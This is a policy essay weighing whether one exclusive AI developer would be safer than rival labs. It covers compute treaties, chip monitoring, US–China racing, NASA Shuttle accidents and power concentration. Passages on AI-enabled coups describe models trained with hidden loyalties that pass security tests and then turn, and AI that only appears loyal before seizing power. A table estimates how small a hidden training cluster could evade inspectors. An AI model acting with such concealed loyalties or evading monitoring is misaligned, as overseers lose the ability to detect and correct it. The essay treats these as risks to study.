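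Customers' choices are weaker evidence. Anthropic's commercial success shows that a company can talk about catastrophic risks from AI and still sell its products, but customers may have chosen Claude because it wrote better code, not because of Anthropic's safety work.

Competition has also weakened companies' safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, partly because it saw little sense in stopping alone while others went ahead. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit company. The new wording is weak evidence of how the company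 works day to day, but the other two changes concern what the companies would do when safety and speed conflict.

Rivalry seems to have encouraged safety work that takes little time, such as publishing measurements and testing finished models, but it weakened promises that might have required a developer to stop. The main exception is OpenAI's pause in August, which followed an accident in its own laboratory.

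## Whether rivals at home and abroad could be kept out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had to decide how fast to move while other companies were free to move faster. A sole developer would escape that pressure only if outsiders could not do frontier AI research. That research requires chips, trained models to build on, ideas about how to train better ones, and people who understand those ideas. Governments have a fair chance of controlling the chips but a poor chance of controlling the ideas, so whether rivals could be kept out depends largely on how far they could get with good ideas and few chips.

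### Chips and data centres

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry. Developers of frontier models scored about 490 in 2025, roughly the score of a market with 20 firms of equal size. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to fast memory, scored 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models.

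Watching a few chip factories would be easier than watching every developer. In the sample Akimitsu used, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones released 68. The sample must define "frontier" broadly to include so many models. However, no single government controls the whole chip supply chain. Taiwan does about 92 percent of the most advanced chip fabrication, and China is building its own industry.

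Data centres are less concentrated than chip factories, but three companies hold 63 percent of the cloud market. The MAGIC proposal would have cloud companies block large training runs, and a rule like that would cover most of the market if only those three applied it. However, the 63 percent is a share of revenue, which is only a rough guide to who has the chips, and it leaves out developers and governments that run their own machines.

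The hardest chips to control are those already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 such chips is easy to find from its size and electricity use, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

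Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. The draft treaty would station people and tamper-proof cameras in the data centres and measure the flow of electricity and data. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting finished models run. Monitoring built into the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect that developing a secure version would take two to five years. Until then, a state that did not trust the inspections could insist that a rival switch its chips off.

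Chips escape control through smuggling, sales to states that refuse inspection, and hoarding by governments. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, that a state expecting a ban has a reason to stockpile chips before it starts. Even a state with nothing to hide may refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres. The danger depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the world total, so even if inspectors found 99 percent of all AI chips, the remaining 1 percent might be enough for a dangerous training run.

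### Models that outsiders already have

Outsiders could start from good models that they can already download. The most recent estimate, Raschka's of 3 December, put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public one, which is among the shortest gaps estimated. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and late May 2026. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for as easily.

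The gap in hacking ability matters more for security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, put it at 6 to 7 months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at 4 to 7 months for a model released in June, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that the same model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

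All these gaps come from a period when outsiders could do research legally. A ban would probably widen them, and a sole developer could widen them further by restricting access to its own models. Some followers catch up by distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer that sold nothing to the public would prevent this, but the public would then get much less from the technology.

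Theft would undo exclusivity faster than distillation. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less.

A stolen model would also be nearly impossible to take back. Developers make many copies during training, and Barnett says that proving every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of dangerous models would be far cheaper for governments than containing them afterwards. This counts against exclusivity as well as open competition, because a sole developer would keep producing the models that outsiders most want to steal. A halt that applied to everybody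 would leave no new models to steal, so it would be easier to police than a halt with one exception.

### How a limit on computing power wears out

The designers of MAGIC acknowledged that a limit on training runs weakens as capable models come to need less computing power. Researchers disagree about how fast that need falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate of two- to sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the least computing power any model had used to reach each level of capability, and got a weighted average of 60-fold a year, with weights chosen by judgment, and a median of 16-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* settles on severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

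One pair of models illustrates how quickly a rival can catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index when it came out in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Kimi K2.5 was trained with about an eleventh as much computing power. Better methods may not explain the whole difference in computing power, because the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and Moonshot was one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distillation.

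The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations when the ban starts, roughly the scale of the leading models of 2025. Training it secretly in a year would then take about 3,200 H100s. The table below shows how that number shrinks if the operations required fall threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. The last column applies their judgment about which data centres inspectors could find.

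| Years after the ban | Operations needed | H100s for a one-year run | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 3,200 | Fair |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,070 | Unclear |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 360 | Unclear |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 120 | Doubtful |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 40 | Poor |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 13 | Owner need not declare them |

If the compute needed for a dangerous training run falls to a third of its previous level each year, the run drops below the treaty's limit after a little more than four years, and the treaty no longer prohibits it. This would take about six and a half years if the compute needed fell by a factor of two each year, about two and a half years at a factor of six, and less than 14 months at a factor of 60. To keep its original safety margin at the threefold rate, the treaty would have to cut its limit to a third every year. By the fourth year the limit would be close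 to 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week.

The table may exaggerate what a small group could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help most in large training runs. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If later gains also depend on scale, a cheat with 100 chips would benefit less from them than a company with 100,000. The example also assumes that research continues at its old pace. Under exclusivity most outside research would stop, but the sole developer would still look for better methods, and each one that leaked would allow the next hidden project to be smaller.

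### Why research is harder to police than training

A large training run needs a building, a power supply and thousands of purchased chips. Research on methods is harder to detect because it can be a small experiment or a page of mathematics, and it looks much like permitted work in medicine or robotics. It can also advance in jumps that an inspector measuring the average rate of progress would not foresee. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress.

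For this reason the MIRI draft restricts research itself. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways to make them. An international body would classify this work as either controlled or prohibited, and governments would monitor the controlled research. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular use, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

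That boundary would be hard to draw. In 1946, Congress gave up on separating basic atomic science from technical information, and the two are closer together in machine learning. A better way to train a model that reads X-rays may also train a better chatbot. The international body could change its definitions as cases arose, which would help it deal with new discoveries but leave researchers unsure what would be legal next year.

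The small number of experts makes enforcement more plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview such people, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations doing similar research. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers. There is a precedent for paying experts to do safer work. A centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge.

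However, many more people could learn the work. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and at least several million have basic technical knowledge of the field. Researchers can also move to a country that refuses interviews. A sole developer could reduce this risk by hiring most of the few hundred critical people, but only if they stayed. OpenAI's history suggests that some would leave to work on their own terms, taking their knowledge of the newest methods with them.

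Exclusivity would also make the interviews less useful. Under a total ban, an expert who is plainly doing frontier research has broken the rules. If one organisation were exempt, thousands of its employees would be doing that research legally, and an inspector would have to find out whether any of them was passing it on to outsiders. A foreign inspector would also want to know whether the host country had a second, secret team.

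Both MIRI papers consider it feasible to find large data centres and track new chips from the factory, but otherwise they judge these tasks quite differently. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their whole scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, though they saw no political will for it. Barnett calls international checks on research challenging and says that nobody can tell in advance when control will have become impossible. MIRI wants a halt, so it has more reason to overstate than understate what inspectors could do. Its doubts about policing research therefore deserve particular weight.

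One assumption is also out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves, but by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had evidence that their models were doing so. If models can do the research, inspectors would have to check what existing models are working on, as well as watching a few hundred people. Barnett considers checking existing models' work much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new model.

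### Legal powers over private research

No American law reserves AI research for one organisation. Scher and colleagues list several older laws that a government could use or copy, but each covers only part of the problem.

The Atomic Energy Act's "born classified" rule has the broadest reach, but it applies only to atomic energy, so Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI. Nobody knows whether the courts would uphold it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case as moot before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech.

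Under the US "deemed exports" rule, a company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even in its own office in the United States. The rule could keep many foreign researchers out of American laboratories, but those researchers might then go home to work for a foreign rival. It also would not stop an American company from competing with the sole developer. The US government treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but by then foreign companies were selling it widely.

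The Invention Secrecy Act, which the government used against George Davida's encryption device, lets the government stop inventors from even using their own inventions. But officials usually learn of an invention from a patent application, and an AI company that keeps its methods as trade secrets does not have to file one.

Congress would probably find it easier to license large training runs than to ban papers about them. Training runs use a great deal of electricity and equipment, and governments license many industrial activities of that kind. A ban on publishing or discussing a method would face the same free-speech objections that defeated Admiral Inman's plan for cryptography. These laws, like the inspectors, would therefore be more effective against companies with large data centres than against a few people with a new idea, and they would not bind a laboratory in Beijing.

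### One Western project and China's response

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might need a couple of years. An American sole developer would face the same limits whenever it wanted to slow down.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether a merger would extend the West's lead over China. They start from the premise that a country with a bigger lead has less reason to hurry. If one project pooled all the Western companies' chips, it might move faster at first, get further ahead of China and then pause at the most dangerous stage. On this argument, a merger could reduce racing later.

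If three equal companies pooled their chips, the merged project could run a training job three times as large. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the gain would equal roughly eight months of normal growth. That would be a useful addition to the American lead over Chinese models, which Epoch AI found to average seven months. But the gain would come only once, and only if the merged project used its chips as effectively as the separate companies had.

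China could copy the move. If five equal Chinese developers pooled their chips, they would gain about a year by the same arithmetic, more than the three Western companies did. These numbers are invented, and Chinese developers may have too few chips to catch up even together, but a country with more scattered resources could gain more from a merger. Hadshar and Davidson also think China might be faster and more efficient at centralising.

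The American lead could also shrink for other reasons. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might mean fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the chips come from. Bureaucracy could be an advantage for somebody who wants slower development everywhere, but it would hurt a plan that relies on getting far enough ahead to pause.

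The pause may be the weakest part of the plan. If a government has justified the project as a way to beat China, officials may find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than separate companies would have had. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after Germany, its original rival, had dropped out.

Hadshar and Davidson think that centralising AI development would probably intensify racing with China. They tentatively oppose it overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stress that they are very uncertain. They argue in part that regulation could restrain several Western companies without merging them, so today's race is not the only alternative. They would reconsider if such regulation proved unworkable, or if China turned out to lack the chips to respond. The White House Accord, which set no limit on speed,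 is slight evidence that such regulation is unworkable.

They also doubt that the market alone will produce a single developer. Training costs are rising, which favours large companies, but if frontier AI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the income and both cover their costs. A government that wanted only one project would probably have to keep the second out by law.

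### Theft from one project or several

A merger would leave fewer security systems for a thief to break into and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would also have more money for security than any of today's companies, and access to the government's best protection. These advantages matter because private companies' networked data centres are, in Arbel and Tokson's view, softer targets than the classified sites that hold nuclear secrets.

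But a single project would be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to provoke more serious attacks, and to do so earlier, before its defences were ready. Merging companies reduces the number of security systems to attack, but it may not reduce the number of employees and buildings, each of which is a possible way in. Los Alamos was fenced and guarded by the army, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

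Better security would probably keep out criminals and poorer states, which could not simply respond by putting more effort into theft. China could increase its efforts, and would have the strongest reason to. So a merger might do more to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to protect the American lead, even though the project would need that lead to slow down.

The comparison also depends on how well a government could protect several companies. It could bar companies from training frontier models until they met strict standards. Companies hoping to earn large sums from AI would have a strong incentive to comply. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why this could not work, but they say they are not security experts and accept that good enough protection might be possible for one project but not for several.

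### Whether the two countries are racing

All this assumes that the United States and China are in a race, as the American government says. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 describes a contest for global dominance, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has written that in military AI "speed wins".

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, reply that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They think a leading country's advantage is temporary unless it conquers or cripples its rival. They also argue that a leader's progress helps its followers advance. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but the model's release in September 2024 showed others that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

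Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print chips. Those leads depend on factories and on practical skill that nobody can download. AI that improves itself is a bigger problem for their argument. They answer that a small lead would become permanent only if each improvement sped up the next, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity instead. Nobody has settled that question. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months at the right time could be decisive, and governments that believe this will compete for that lead.

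Their point about followers has a consequence for exclusivity that they do not discuss. If Chinese developers advance largely by copying, an American sole developer that slowed down would also slow them, because there would be less to copy. Its lead would last longer during a pause than the six-month estimate suggests. If Chinese developers would find the same methods by themselves, the lead would disappear in about six months. The quick successes of Chinese developers since 2024 fit either explanation.

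Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether China is trying to win a race to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy and control that surrounded nuclear weapons, and no public sign that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

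This evidence concerns what China does in public, where a secret programme would leave little trace. Chinese companies can also be close behind without a national plan, because they compete for customers. A commercial rival three months behind puts some of the same pressure on a sole American developer as a government project would. But it is easier to provoke a government that has no such project than to calm it down afterwards. Both papers warn that the United States could start the race it fears by acting as if one were under way, and Beijing would find it hard to see a merger of all American laboratories under state direction as anything other than racing.

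### Whether a national project would invite sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race may attack its rival instead of speeding up its own work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking data centres. They expected the threat of sabotage to deter both sides from trying to win outright, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike.

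Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption usually used to justify a national project makes the project likely to start a war. The assumption is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage. Rivals who believe this have a strong reason to stop the project by force before it succeeds. A project that nobody expected to be decisive would be safer, but there would be less reason to build it.

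Rendall and colleagues take this danger seriously but give several reasons why an attack might never come. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks may not stop a large programme. Bombing would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless from outside, and it is hard to imagine either government taking that risk. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

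Deterrence by sabotage therefore requires each side to know how far the other had progressed, early enough to act. AI is harder to monitor than missiles, and companies often keep their best models secret. A government without this knowledge might attack too early, over a project that would have failed, or too late to make a difference.

Merging the laboratories could either encourage or deter sabotage. If there were several companies, an attacker would have to disable all of them, and the survivors might hire the victims' staff. With a single project, an attacker would have only one organisation to infiltrate, even if its computers were in many places. But an attack on a state project would also be an attack on the state, which might deter some attackers who would risk sabotaging a company.

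If the threat of sabotage worked as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped, it would limit the speed of a national project without any treaty. The project would have to stay slow enough, and open enough to foreign monitoring, that no rival felt driven to attack it. That is close to a common rule between states, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it. An international consortium that included China would remove China's main reason for sabotage, unless Beijing believed that the American members were keeping the best results for themselves.

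## Power and safety decisions inside a sole developer

A sole developer with no rivals at home or abroad would still have to satisfy whoever paid for it. It would have a budget to defend, teams that wanted more computing power, and a director who wanted results. Such pressures can undermine safety. For most of the Space Shuttle's working life, NASA was the only American organisation that could put people into orbit, yet it lost two crews after its schedules had crowded out safety work.

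### Two Shuttle accidents

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had overstretched its resources to keep its own promises. NASA had advertised the Shuttle as routine and economical, which required frequent flights. In 1985 it could barely manage nine flights, yet it was projecting 24 a year by 1990. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week, and technicians took 45 parts from other Shuttles to get Challenger ready. NASA reviewed Challenger's readiness while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors found eroded seals in that mission's boosters.

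The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the presidential commission concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the objection. The commission also noticed that in many hours of testimony, no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, whom nobody had invited to the discussion.

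No one outside NASA pressed for a launch that day, but the pressure had built up over years. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) admitted that Congress and the White House had contributed to it by expecting reliable schedules and competitive prices. The report put less blame on poor communication than the commission did. Managers had known for years that the seals were faulty, and kept flying the shuttle during a 27-month repair programme.

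The Shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The space race with the Soviet Union had ended more than a decade earlier. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA lost its best argument for funding when it lost its rival, but it did not reduce its ambitions. The Shuttle programme's purchasing power fell by 40 percent in ten years, and NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. Losing its rival therefore left NASA with less money for safety, while the launch schedule stayed demanding.

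The schedule pressure before the second accident came from a single date. NASA's space station was late and over budget, and in 2001 the agency tried to regain the trust of the White House and Congress by promising to launch a key section on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic at first, but after delays in 2002, meeting it would have taken ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA sent its managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board sided with the workforce. A similar piece of foam had come off during a flight in October 2002. NASA asked for an explanation but let the deadline for it slip until after Columbia's launch.

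NASA changed its organisation after Challenger, including by creating a new safety office, but it did not give the office the direct authority over safety that the presidential commission had recommended. By 2003 schedule pressure had returned and safety staff were again staying silent.

### How far the comparison holds

Challenger is weaker evidence than it first appears, because NASA was competing with Europe's Ariane programme to sell satellite launches. The House Committee on Science and Technology blamed NASA's attempt to become a "quasicompetitive business operation" for putting productivity ahead of safety. Columbia is a better test because, by then, President Reagan had taken the Shuttle out of the commercial satellite business in 1986 and the Russians had become partners in the space station.

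NASA was also short of money, whereas a sole AI developer might earn enormous sums. But a developer that depended on a legislature could lose funding once the fear that created it faded, as NASA did. The two Shuttle accidents also cannot show that an agency with competitors would have been safer, because investigators study organisations after they fail, and nobody knows how many crews two rival Shuttle operators would have lost.

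One part of the record favours exclusivity. NASA stopped flying Shuttles for 32 months after Challenger while it redesigned the boosters. An AI company with rivals a few weeks behind would find it very hard to pause that long. But NASA paused only after the accident, which killed only the people on board. A developer whose first serious accident was a global catastrophe would have no chance to improve afterwards.

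An AI consortium would face pressures much like NASA's. Member states that had paid for it would want medicines and economic growth by some date, and the director would be tempted to promise one. Exclusivity might even add to the pressure, because a body that has shut down everyone else's research has to show that it can do the work itself. Pressure can also come from an organization's own ambition. The presidential commission described a "can-do" attitude that made NASA reluctant to refuse an exciting challenge. NASA itself proposed to insurers that it rescue two stranded satellites, and in 1984 it designed and flew the mission within ten months. The mission succeeded, but it used staff and attention that the routine flights needed.

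Teams inside a sole developer could also race one another for computing power and credit. In the Shuttle programme, managers of the separate parts felt more accountable to their own NASA centres than to the programme as a whole, and one centre failed to pass on important safety information. A director who gave the most chips to the team with the most impressive model would encourage the same behaviour. But the stakes would be lower than between companies, since a team that came second would still have an employer. The director could also order both teams to slow down. A government may also create internal competition deliberately when it wants faster results, as the United States did when it founded Livermore.

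### How exclusive control concentrates power

A developer could be careful about accidents and still use its position to dominate everyone else. In a research note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson worked out how power would shift if all Western frontier projects merged into one.

The merged project would have more chips, money and staff than any company has now, and no other Western organisation would have comparable systems. Today a company that refuses to sell its best model risks losing customers to one that will. A sole developer could keep its strongest systems to itself for as long as it liked.

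Wrongdoing would be harder to discover in a sole developer. Rival companies can gain by exposing one another's faults, and they employ people who understand frontier models. After a merger, most of those experts would work for the organisation that needed scrutiny, and the remaining outsiders would fall behind as its methods changed.

The rest of the world would also get less use of advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. Hadshar and Davidson are less concerned about chatbots than about future systems that could greatly increase what people can do. Anyone without access to such systems would lose influence to those with access.

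Many countries already face a version of this problem. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). If a state relies on foreign systems, the supplier's country could copy its data, withhold the best models or threaten to cut off service, but if it avoids them, its economy and army may fall behind. For now, a government that quarrels with one American company can buy from another, but it would lose that option if there were only one developer.

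Finally, the developer and one government would grow closer. The American president has limited time, so a single project would get far more attention than each of several companies does. The project would gain the state's money and legal powers, and the state would gain the project's AI. Each would then have less reason to expose the other's abuses.

### Seizing power with few people

In 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar described how one person or a very small group could use advanced AI to carry out a coup, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only them. The head of an AI project could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later bought, so that military robots would pass their security tests and then turn against the government. Insiders could also keep exclusive access to systems far better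 than any person at hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and use them to gain power step by step.

Coups have always needed the help of many people, some of whom may refuse, delay or warn others. Employees have similar power inside companies. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which helped bring Sam Altman back after the board fired him. They used their power against the board that was supposed to supervise him, so employee power is not always a safeguard. But a chief executive who depends on hundreds of researchers has to persuade them. As AI takes over more of the research, there are fewer people to persuade and fewer who might notice something wrong and report it.

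AI workers could in principle be better safeguards than human workers. A model trained to refuse illegal orders would have no career to lose, and every copy would refuse in the same way. That uniformity would be dangerous if the training went wrong or the director had secretly changed it, because there would be no independent minority to object.

A company might reach such a position without a merger. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Police forces, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to defend people against other AI. If no other system could match the leader's, a government would have to rely on the company's AI for protection against the company itself. The company could also keep its systems off the market and use them to develop weapons that threatened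 the American military.

This outcome depends on how quickly AI improves itself, and so far followers have kept up. A legal monopoly would deliberately create the gap between one company and the rest that Cotra fears could arise by accident. But if one company is likely to pull far ahead anyway, having three companies today gives much less protection than it seems to.

### Whether power would make the developer careless

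Concentrated power could undermine safety as well as liberty. A sole developer would have no rivals to compete with on safety, and Hadshar and Davidson point out that it would also have less reason to show that its systems serve the public rather than their makers. A director who had trained a hidden loyalty into a model would have to keep away inspectors who might find it, and those inspectors are also the people most likely to discover that a model is deceiving its developers.

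Some people who study AI-enabled coups add that an attempted coup would make it much easier for AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to give their AI systems control of weapons or institutions, and would have few people to supervise them. If the systems had only appeared loyal, they would already have most of what they needed to take power.

An opposing argument is that a secure monopolist should be patient, like the lone lab in Gan's model, because it will own much of the future if nothing goes wrong and so has more to lose than anyone else. That may be true of a developer that is sure of keeping its position. But a leader who expected to lose control at the next election, or when a licence expired, would have a reason to rush towards systems that could make the position permanent.

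### Seven safety features for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for making a single project careful. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven features for a centralised project. She took no position on whether the American government should centralise AGI development.

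| Feature | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in training scale, and when a model shows a listed ability; they can dissent without fear of retaliation |
| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run; a longer pause needs approval from more senior people |
| Board | Technical experts have legal power to refuse new training runs and new uses of a model |
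| Audit and risk estimates | One team checks safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks foreign progress and plans for theft, threats of war and an internal coup |
| Verification research | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty |
| Plan for automated research | The board approves limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they speed up the work |

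Several of these rules would have helped at NASA. Before the Challenger disaster, Morton Thiokol effectively had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to prove that proceeding was safe. They would have to do this, at a minimum, before training, after its first stage, before any internal use and before the model received new permissions. Each time, more than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. A dissenter could stay anonymous by sending a representative to a panel outside the usual chain of command. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's leaders. Critical messages in American intelligence once took about nine and a half hours to arrive, and a system that works this way brought the delay below an hour within a year of starting.

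Exclusivity would also make these rules easier to keep. A sole developer could set one threshold for stopping development and keep to it, whereas companies have weakened similar promises because their competitors might not stop.

The plan's main difficulty is that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following her rules would delay AGI until the science caught up. The project's funders may not accept that delay, since she expects its purpose to be reaching AGI before America's adversaries. Safety rules can be overridden, as when NASA's managers flew the shuttle despite their rules about falling foam. Her separate intelligence office might help a little, because the people building the models would not be the ones reporting how close China was.

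The features protect less against abuse of power, which she mostly leaves outside the paper's scope. To limit the board's own power, she would confine it as far as possible to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others. But a model that obeyed the president's every order, even illegal ones, might still be perfectly controllable and pass every technical test. In her plan for responding to an internal coup, she mentions emergency shutdowns and military intervention, which would work only if the plotters did not already control the data centres or the army.

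### An international project with divided keys

William MacAskill wants several governments to restrain one another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his design, modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project on their territory and contract the project's work to one or more companies. Non-member states that also stopped frontier training would get shares, cheap access to AI and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty.

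The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the basic principles it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree.

The rule about founders could be all that prevents the United States from deciding everything by itself. Investors could buy up to 23 percent of the shares, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all of those shares and the vote count excluded them, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, which is just over two-thirds.

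MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the American government ignores the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and give each founding country part of the key, so that unlocking a model would require six of the nine countries.

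To break these safeguards, a government would have to seize buildings or defeat encryption, not just change its policy. The safeguards still have gaps. A model's parameters must be in usable form while it runs, so a state that controlled the building might find a way to copy them. The United States could also disconnect the switches in its own half of the data centres. A founder that could use a switch alone could threaten to halt the whole project during a trade dispute.

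The design would slow development less than its safeguards suggest. To get well ahead of everyone else, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill would accept earlier AGI in return for more control, including the ability to pause later. But the major decisions he lists do not include the pace of training, so the United States, with most of the votes, could apparently set it alone. The first treaty would last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. The members might therefore negotiate the permanent arrangements when the project and the United States were stronger than ever.

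MacAskill prefers this to an American project because democratic governments that fear one another are likely to demand checks. He is less sure that it is better than well-regulated private companies, and his doubts include bureaucracy and concentrated power.

### Selling access and inviting auditors

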